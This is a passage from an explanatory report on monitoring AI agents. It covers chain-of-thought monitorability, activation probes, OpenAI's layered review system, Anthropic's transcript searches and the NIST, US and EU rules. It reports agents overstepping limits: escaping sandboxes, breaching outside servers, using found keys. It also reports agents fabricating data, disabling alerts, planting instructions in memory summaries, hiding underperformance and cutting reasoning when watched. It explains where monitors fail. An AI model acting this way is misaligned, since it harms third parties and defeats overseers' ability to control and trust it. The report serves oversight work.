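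OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) tested the method more broadly, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe. In some tests, a hint is planted and the monitor must judge whether it changed the answer. In others, the monitor must identify which of a few possible solutions the model followed, or predict a measurable result, such as cheating. The score, g-mean², is essentially recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves alone. A perfect monitor scores 1, one that never raises an alarm scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

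Most leading models at the time were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so, and longer reasoning made monitoring easier. OpenAI found that a small model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly while being easier to monitor, though it needed more computing. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped, and the reasoning behind its reply revealed more than the reply itself. Two large training runs showed no meaningful loss of monitorability, though OpenAI warned that larger runs might.

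Training on a flawed reward can make a model's reasoning much less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) evaluated open models after training that gave cheating a high reward. On two versions of the measure, g-mean² averaged 0.13 and 0.17 with GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor, and 0.04 and 0.05 with GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model.

The newest models have weakened chain-of-thought monitoring further. In March 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, it tested whether GPT-6 Astra could follow arbitrary instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.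 A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it.

Astra also needs written reasoning less often. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that without writing any reasoning, Astra solves half of the mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, and that it did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

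In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that reads only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra writes less and sometimes nothing. Most of the gap closed at greater lengths of reasoning. A monitor that reads only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though in one test this was because Astra hid stolen data less skilfully. A monitor that reads both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

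In one experiment, OpenAI also told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but not its actions. Nobody asked Astra to hide anything, but it wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor's recall fell substantially from 100%. Some harmful runs contained no reasoning. A monitor that also read the actions still caught every harmful run.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, because the actions look like honest mistakes. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to, and OpenAI reports that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol.

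Astra still cannot hide everything. During a programming task, OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems that it can solve only with written reasoning. A monitor that read everything always detected this extra work. Reading the reasoning is therefore most useful for catching misbehaviour that takes a lot of thought, but fewer and fewer tasks require written reasoning.

Models' written reasoning will probably continue to become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that better text prediction in early training and some changes in model design improve a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over the reasoning it does write. The researchers call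 these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's documentation for the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

Suppliers often show customers only a summary of an AI system's reasoning, or nothing. In the UK institute's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. A company that plans to monitor reasoning should first check that its supplier reliably provides it.

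### Activation probes

A probe reads the numbers inside the model instead of its text. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, its activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the products and raises an alert if the total passes a threshold:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. Developers learn the weights from labelled examples, such as malicious and harmless requests. With 4,000 activations, a score takes about 4,000 multiplications, and the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives this reuse as the reason probes need less computation than having another language model read the text. It also cites work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations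 and signs of deception, often earlier than text classifiers did.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that a probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a separate monitor model. In the paper's method for improving the detection of malicious requests, developers add a short instruction after the request that asks the model to classify it, and the probe reads the activations that follow. Even asking for a choice between "A" and "B" without explaining the letters helped the probe rank malicious requests above harmless ones. Naming the real criterion improved precision at the low false positive rates a company would need. Each probe was tested on a benchmark not used in its training, but all the benchmarks consisted of chat-style text, so they are a limited guide to agents, which read long files and tool results.

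Probes are not always the best detector, even when they are available. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested how well probes detect hallucinations, the false statements that models invent, and compared them with a simpler signal, the model's confidence in its own output. In every model above 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards, confidence did as well as the probe or better. But the probe could raise an alarm before the model had written anything. Using the same internal signal to correct the errors failed in all seven models tested.

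Only an organisation that runs the model can read its activations, so a customer of a hosted model depends on the supplier to do so. The same applies to methods that read a model's attention, its internal record of which earlier tokens affected its output. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites one such method that detects malicious tool descriptions with an average precision of 94–99%. Developers also have to retrain a probe when they replace the model, because the new model's activations mean something different. A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, so one for malicious requests would not have flagged the accountant's ordinary request.

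OpenAI is studying activation monitoring as an alternative to reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond examining the chain of thought. A probe of the model's activations might detect deliberate underperformance that appears in neither the reasoning nor the actions, but the published results do not yet show that it would work on a model like Astra.

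### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it reads | How it decides | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Tool calls and their arguments | Match or no match | Under a millisecond per check | Anything the author did not foresee or the log leaves out |
| Input and output classifiers | One text at a time | Probability above a threshold | One run of a small model per text | Harm that depends on the request or on several messages together |
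| Drift tests | Counts by category | Size of the change since an earlier period | Almost nothing | Single mistakes and changes inside a category |
| Agent baselines | Order and type of calls | Distance from earlier tasks | Little to run, much to build | Wrong actions that follow the usual pattern |
| Monitor models | Request, actions and results | Judgement by a language model | Up to tens of thousands of tokens per task | Facts the monitor lacks, and convincing cover stories |
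| Chain-of-thought reading | The model's written reasoning | Judgement by a language model | Extra tokens for the monitor | Intent that the model does not write down |
| Activation probes | The model's internal numbers | Weighted sum above a threshold | About a millionth of a monitor model's computing | Properties the probe did not learn |

The cheapest method would have been the most useful in Leeds, because only the supplier list contained the relevant fact. A company can start by writing rules for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as payments and messages with personal data, and run them on every call. Monitor models can then read the transcripts that the rules select, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how much the rules miss.

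A model's actions give little evidence that it is deliberately doing poor work, so a company has to compare its results with those of another model or a person on the same task.

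## What has monitoring caught inside AI companies, and how well does it work?

The companies that build the most capable models also use them as agents to write code, run experiments and help train later models. They monitor these agents with several of the methods above at once, mostly by reviewing transcripts after the agent has acted. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from the companies themselves. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, identifies only two developers that have published information about this monitoring, OpenAI and Anthropic.

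### OpenAI's coding agents up to March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's most powerful model at the time, read each agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. OpenAI said this monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, that the rest came mostly from local or custom set-ups, and that people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

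By then the monitor had run for five months and processed tens of millions of transcripts, IT Brief Australia reported. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and in many of them staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as a model that schemes coherently against its developers.

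The agents did misbehave in smaller ways. Some tried to upload files to the public internet, and some called other copies of themselves to get around a restriction. In one case, a script asked a model for the time hundreds of times, and the model began to answer with instructions, including one to delete the user's access keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like confusion than a serious attempt at prompt injection, though the model could also have been trying to make the questions stop. Overall, the company found its models too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task, and saw no motives beyond that.

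These figures show how much the monitor read and how often it raised an alert, but not its recall. OpenAI's only evidence on recall was that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported independently, plus others. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave obviously 50 times and subtly 50 times, and employees report only obvious cases. A monitor that catches all the obvious cases and 15 of the subtle ones would flag everything the employees reported, yet its recall would be 65%.

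### The July incident

The 99.9% also applied only to coding traffic, and the most serious incident of the year began outside it. Diario TI's *OpenAI* summarises the company's account. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased research model were taking a test of hacking ability. They got around the controls that kept them off the internet and coordinated their work on an improvised message board. They then ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, and obtained credentials there. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

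OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for those tests. A coverage figure is therefore only as reliable as the company's list of places where it runs its models. If coding agents account for most of the traffic, a company can monitor 99.9% of what it counts and still leave its riskiest experiments unmonitored.

In August OpenAI paused its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By the end of October the company had a much larger monitoring system.

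### Four layers of review

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out the new system in layers, with little computing per case at the start and more later on. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI describe what each layer does:

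- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, the cheap classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms in return. It is still studying whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends on a random 5% of the activity that they don't flag.
- Layer 1 is a reviewer model. It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
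- Layer 2 is an investigating agent, which takes up the cases that the reviewer flags. It can read the agent's whole history, find out what a test was for, and run code in an isolated environment. A security version looks for events that need a response now, such as an escape from a sandbox. An alignment version looks for behaviour that deserves research.
- Layer 3 covers sensitive work. It compares the transcript with network logs, other telemetry and past incidents before it decides whether to alert a person.

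OpenAI sends its largest training runs and internal Codex traffic straight to the reviewer, without using the probes first. The reviewer checks them whenever an agent ends its turn and hands back control, or summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context window. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, because an agent can work for hours within a single turn.

The summaries need their own check because the agent later relies on them as its memory. In September OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had written unrelated instructions into 27 of its summaries, including some to disregard its normal constraints. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model had also added instructions to hide mistakes from the user. Both cases are among six in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). In a third, models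 in separate training tasks left messages for one another in an internal software repository. A reviewer that reads one transcript at a time might see only a harmless note, which is a reason for the last layer to look at evidence outside the conversation.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. It also monitors most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

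### What the layers catch between them

OpenAI has published no detection rates for these layers, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that agents take 1,000,000 turns, of which 100 are bad. The probes flag 8% of all turns, which is 80,000, and catch 95 of the bad ones. A 5% sample of the other 920,000 turns adds 46,000, so the reviewer reads 126,000 turns. On average, the sample contains a quarter of one bad turn, because the probes missed five and one in twenty of those gets in. With a recall of 90%, the reviewer catches

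0.90 × (95 + 0.05 × 5) = 85.7

or about 86 of the 100. A reviewer that read everything would catch 90. The probes therefore save 87% of the reading and lose about four bad turns.

The reviewer also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, about 1,260 of them go to the investigating agent. Suppose this agent confirms 95% of the true cases and 5% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Turns that remain | Bad turns among them |
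|---|---|---|
| All activity | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| After the probes and the sample | 126,000 | 95 |
| After the reviewer | 1,345 | 86 |
| After the investigating agent | 144 | 81 |

People can read 144 cases, and more than half are real. But every layer that removes false alarms also removes some real ones, so a company that reports only its first layer's recall (95% here) overstates the share of real cases that reach a person.

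The random sample adds almost nothing to the total, but it can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour that the probes don't recognise, though it often misses rare ones. If all 100 bad turns were of such a kind, the probes would catch none, but the sample would contain about five, and the reviewer would have a 99% chance of flagging at least one. With only ten such turns, the chance would fall to 37%.

All of this assumes that the layers make their mistakes independently. If the reviewer's ten misses instead include the five turns that the probes miss, it catches 90 of the 95 that the probes pass on. The total rises from 86 to 90, because a shared miss counts only once in a chain of filters. But the company can no longer see what the probes miss, because the reviewer would find nothing in the random sample and the probes would seem to catch everything. Adding a second reviewer with the same recall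 would cut the reviewers' misses from 10% to 1% if its errors were independent, but would change nothing if it missed the same turns.

### A replay and a real alert

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the July agents. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to stop the agents.

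The replay shows that the old gap in coverage was damaging, but it is an easy test of recall because OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to this incident and because many agents misbehaved over several days. That gave the monitors many chances to catch them, whereas a single quiet act of sabotage would give only one. If the agents took 20 bad turns in the first half-hour and each turn had an independent 20% chance of being caught, the chance of at least one alert would be about 99%.

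Nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models behaved in July, but their work did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

A live alert is better evidence. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a fault in the set-up of DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses, and reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that staff could investigate while training was still under way. OpenAI then halted training and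 evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

In that case the isolation failed, but the monitoring worked, as a second safeguard should. This is still one success that the company chose to report, and the list would not include an escape that no monitor flagged. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the environment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

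### From an alert to a stopped agent

When paging is on, OpenAI's highest-priority alerts usually reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Because of false alarms, only alerts about the largest training runs can page staff at any hour. Paging is limited to office hours for most other work and is off for internal Codex traffic.

This weakens the lesson of the replay, since the July incident began in an evaluation, not a training run. Office hours of nine to six on weekdays would cover 45 of the week's 168 hours. An alert at six on a Friday evening could then wait 63 hours, twice the margin that the replay found. Some critical alerts already pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause it whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Such a safeguard matters more than a faster reviewer because it works even when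 nobody is available to review the alert.

A pause also has to take effect quickly. OpenAI's Control Room system stops a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each research project having its own off switch. An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds would make three or four more calls in 35 seconds, compared with about 108 in the 18 minutes between the September escape and the start of human review.

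Even the fastest of these times is too slow for a short task. The agent in Leeds took about ten seconds to send the payroll summary to the wrong firm. Stopping a single wrong message like that requires a check before the agent sends it, though later review can still shorten an incident that lasts for hours.

Pausing the model may not stop a script it started, and a password it copied stays valid until somebody changes it. The July agents had obtained credentials from another company, which OpenAI could not revoke by itself. Responders therefore have to revoke the credentials of the agent and any helpers it started, and tell the owners of any other credentials it found. The trace of the task should list them. Revoking access is easier if each agent has its own credential, since cutting off a shared service account may also stop other jobs, such as nightly backups.

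Pausing an agent before withdrawing its access is safer, because an agent that loses access in the middle of a task may look for another way in. In one of OpenAI's September cases, a model was given a routine question about earnings figures in a California county. It found an exposed access key and used it without permission, and when it still could not get the figures, it made them up. Responders should also save the transcript and system records before anyone restarts the work, and then find out which safeguard failed.

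OpenAI gives customers less help with alerts than it gives its own staff. A version of the system monitors tool use by its most capable models when customers run them, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user why, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. It covers only some of the ways programs can call the models, and agreements not to retain customers' data can limit what it can monitor. A company that buys an agent built on these models therefore needs its own staff to respond to alerts.

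Developers also have to decide whether to penalise an agent in training when a monitor flags it. OpenAI's experiment with coding tasks showed that a model can learn to hide its intent if it loses reward when a monitor flags its reasoning. OpenAI therefore keeps flagged examples in the training run and leaves their reward unchanged. It tracks the flags during training and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause the run, according to *How we measure alignment*. This protects the monitor, but the training does not correct the behaviour that the monitor found.

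### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

Anthropic's best-documented work is a search of past records. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents in which a model broke into real organisations' systems. In all three, Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it.

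Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case. The July review had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR. One showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, about seven months before the company found out.

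Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That result is reassuring about whether other models had broken into outside systems. It provides little evidence about sabotage inside the company's own network, which can happen without leaving a public address in the transcript. Finding the four known incidents again is also weak evidence that the search catches most incidents, because Anthropic knew about these four when it designed the search. Even a search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would find all four about once in 20 tries.

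The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* doubts that many other developers could run an investigation on this scale, and notes that duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. Anthropic could run the search only because it had kept the transcripts. With the shorter retention periods common for ordinary logs, the January records might have been deleted by August.

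At both companies, the incidents began in tests of hacking ability, which are unusually hard to monitor. The agent is instructed to attack servers in these tests, so a monitor that looks for attacks will flag nearly every run. The monitor needs to detect attacks on real servers, but a transcript may not show whether a server is real. In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary, so a monitor that looked for bad intent in the reasoning might have found none. The network log would have shown a connection to an outside address, which a fixed rule can easily detect.

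### What outsiders can check

GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge either company's monitoring from the information published so far. Both companies test it with synthetic attacks, which are made-up transcripts of the harmful things a misaligned model might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many survive the later filters and reach a person. GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

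1. Report the share of model output that they monitor, for each type of use.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the whole system sends to human reviewers.
3. Report the share of those that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble what a real attack would look like, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

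Multiplying the first three figures gives an estimate of overall recall. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its agents' activity, its system sends 80% of attacks to a person, and reviewers escalate 85% of what they receive. The company would act on about 65% of attacks. If it published only that its monitor flags 95% of synthetic attacks, readers would get a much better impression.

OpenAI's October account partly meets the first and fourth recommendations by listing the monitored work and reporting alert times. It does not meet the second or third. OpenAI also has not made a case that the problem is under control. In September it wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer".

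In a risk report published in August 2026 and covering the period up to mid-July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists among Anthropic's disclosures an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

Outsiders have begun to make their own assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment period ended on 16 March, so the report does not cover the monitoring system that OpenAI built after the July incident.

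Testers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the version of OpenAI's monitoring system that was in use until 21 July. One gap may have left about a tenth of the coding traffic unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the gaps.

More such checks are coming. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four break-ins for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations work inside the company, and METR's work will include assessing the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

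Some researchers consider the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The limit on talking to employees may matter most for assessing monitoring, because the people who answer the alerts know which ones they have stopped reading, and transcripts don't show this.

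### One strong monitor or several different ones

Companies often build their monitors from the same models they are watching. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, call such monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally. They propose that outside assessors separately test several claims about the monitors, including coverage (monitors run everywhere), capability (they would detect a rogue agent) and trust (the monitors are trustworthy).

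On capability alone, the strongest available model is the best choice of monitor. In OpenAI's tests, monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors running on Terra and Luna, two other models of the same generation. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from tuning the monitor's instructions for Sol. A weaker model may also fail to understand what a stronger agent is doing, particularly when the agent gives a convincing reason for a forbidden change.

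A company monitors an agent because it doesn't fully trust the model, so a second copy of that model deserves no more trust as a monitor. The copy may find the same excuses persuasive, or, if the model were scheming, it might deliberately not report what it sees. An OpenAI researcher agrees that this is a concern but thinks the strongest models should still do most of the monitoring for now, because the misbehaviour found so far comes mainly from a fixation on completing the task. OpenAI also has several different monitors, including older models, read each transcript.

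Suppose the strong monitor has a recall of 90%, the older model has a recall of 70%, and the company investigates whatever either flags. If their errors are independent, together they catch 97%. If the older model catches only what the strong one also catches, the total stays at 90%. Either way, the company pays for a second reading. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and they seldom flag the same ones, false alarms nearly double.

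The second monitor may therefore seem not worth running for average cases, but it is more useful if the strong monitor overlooks one type of misbehaviour by models like itself. The strong monitor's recall on that type might be close to zero, and the company would have to rely on the older model's 70%. The second model's training should differ as much as possible from the first's. A small model trained on the large one's output may have the same faults. A business that buys agents from one supplier can choose a monitor from another, but an AI developer that used another company's monitor would have to show its confidential work to a competitor.

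A company can also test whether its monitor favours agents that run on the same model. It could plant 200 transcripts in which such an agent misbehaves, and 200 matching ones in which a different model does the same things. If the monitor catches about 90% of the cases, a difference of more than about six percentage points between the catch rates for the two sets would be unlikely to arise by chance. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the monitor is impartial, since a capable monitor may recognise the planted cases as a test.

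### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

Even an honest and capable monitor is no use if the agent can interfere with it. OpenAI has found agents weakening its internal monitoring during two coding tasks and does not yet have a satisfying explanation (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

Developers give agents broad access to their code, and GovAI notes that they increasingly rely on agents for safety research and model training too. An agent might therefore edit its monitor in the course of its work, without intending to escape oversight. It may also treat an alert as an obstacle to finishing its task.

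Permissions therefore protect the monitor better than instructions do. The agent's account should not be able to change its own records, the monitor's instructions and thresholds, or the list of people the monitor alerts. The off switch should also be outside the agent's environment, as it is in Control Room. An agent can draft an improvement to the monitoring code, but a person should approve it with the help of tests the agent did not write.

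The company also needs to notice if the protection fails. It can send a planted case through the whole system every hour and check that the alert arrives on a responder's phone. If the alert does not arrive, the company should pause the agents until staff know why. An agent should not control any part of the path from its records to the person who can stop it.

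## What do standards and laws require?

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their monitoring themselves, and no law requires anything like their layers of reviewers. An organisation that buys AI usually needs an outside standard to work from, if only because a customer or regulator may ask for one. At the end of 2026 there is a lot of advice, much of it unfinished, and a European law whose main monitoring duties start in December 2027.

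### How NIST is fitting its controls to AI

NIST is adapting its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI through overlays. An overlay is a published set of adjustments that fits a general catalogue to one kind of system. It can add controls, fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, or explain how a control applies. In January, NIST (2026) published a sample, an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. The overlay covers models that forecast or classify, such as those that predict which machines will break down or, from CVs, which applicants will do well.

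The outline assumes that the organisation already runs NIST's "moderate" baseline, the controls for systems whose failure would do serious harm. NIST's staff matched known attacks on AI with controls in the catalogue and wrote extra guidance for 11 of them. Four bear directly on monitoring:

| Control | What the draft adds for predictive AI |
|---|---|
| SI-4(2), automated real-time analysis | Track every interaction with the training data and algorithms, and all activity around the model once it is in use. Look for attempts to corrupt or evade the model and for responses outside its normal range. |
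| AC-6, least privilege | Apply it to programs and AI agents as well as people. Consider giving each training pipeline, model service and monitoring agent its own identity, and limit service accounts to specific data, model files and computers. |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Include machine-learning libraries and model files. Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. |
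| SC-5(3), denial-of-service detection | Watch for uncontrolled queries, corrupting data and performance outside set thresholds. Make sure that the model does not exhaust its own computers by retraining without limit. |

Suppose an applicant submits the same CV 300 times under different names, changing one line each time and noting which versions lead to an interview. A web server would record 300 ordinary uploads. A team that followed the guidance on SI-4(2) would also record the model's scores, and could notice that somebody was working out how the model makes decisions.

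However, NIST left the requirements of all four controls unchanged. It rewrote the discussion that accompanies each control and, for RA-5, filled in the times for scanning. An assessor who tests only the wording of the requirements would find little new to check.

NIST's outline lists continuous monitoring (CA-7) only among 48 more controls that NIST may include, along with log review (AU-6) and the main system-monitoring control (SI-4). The outline gives no guidance on these controls, so NIST has not yet proposed how often an organisation should retest a model that may have drifted.

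NIST plans five volumes:

- 8605, an overview and the method
- 8605A, using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- 8605B, adapting and using generative AI
- 8605C, controls for AI developers
- 8605D, using AI agents, alone or in groups

NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In October 2026 it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). After the change, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as its newest document. The volume on agents is planned last, and companies are already running office agents without it.

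The overlays will be voluntary even when finished. According to NIST, organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they want. Agencies must apply the SP 800-53 baselines, but the overlays do not require anyone else to do so.

### What US federal agencies must do

The firmest federal requirement is in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The requirement covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that helps decide who receives disability benefits would normally count, but an agent that books meeting rooms would not. National security systems are exempt.

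Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, train its operators and make sure people can oversee it. Once it is running, they must monitor it, with periodic human review. The monitoring should be able to detect changes in the system, its data or the setting in which staff use it, so agencies in effect have to look for drift. The memorandum doesn't specify a monitoring frequency, a minimum recall or a log format.

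As issued, M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document these practices and required them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. The office can amend or replace a memorandum without a vote in Congress, and M-25-21 replaced an earlier one after about a year, so an agency should check for later changes before relying on these terms. The memorandum places no duties on private companies, although government suppliers may face the same requirements in their contracts.

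### The EU AI Act, article by article

The European Union's AI Act binds private companies too. Its main monitoring duties concern high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits (Annex III), and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work.

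In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. These sections will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers said they moved the dates because both the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were behind schedule.

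Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help people recognise dangerous situations and significant modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The Act lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

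Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer's duties in full. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor how the system operates. Like providers, they must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell workers and their representatives.

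If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, they must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A breach of Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

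*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. A company should be able to say who the reviewer is, what prompts them to intervene and how problems are escalated, and to show what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Article 72 requires providers to set up a system for monitoring their product after sale. The system must collect and analyse data on the product's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Providers must include a written monitoring plan in their technical documentation. The 2026 amendments replaced a planned mandatory template for this plan with guidance that includes a voluntary one. The European Commission will publish the guidance by 2 September 2027, three months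 before the rules for the listed uses start.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These are incidents such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the law firm Freshfields' account of the Commission's draft guidance, gives the limit as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and two days in the most urgent cases. The limit for a death is ten days. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*.

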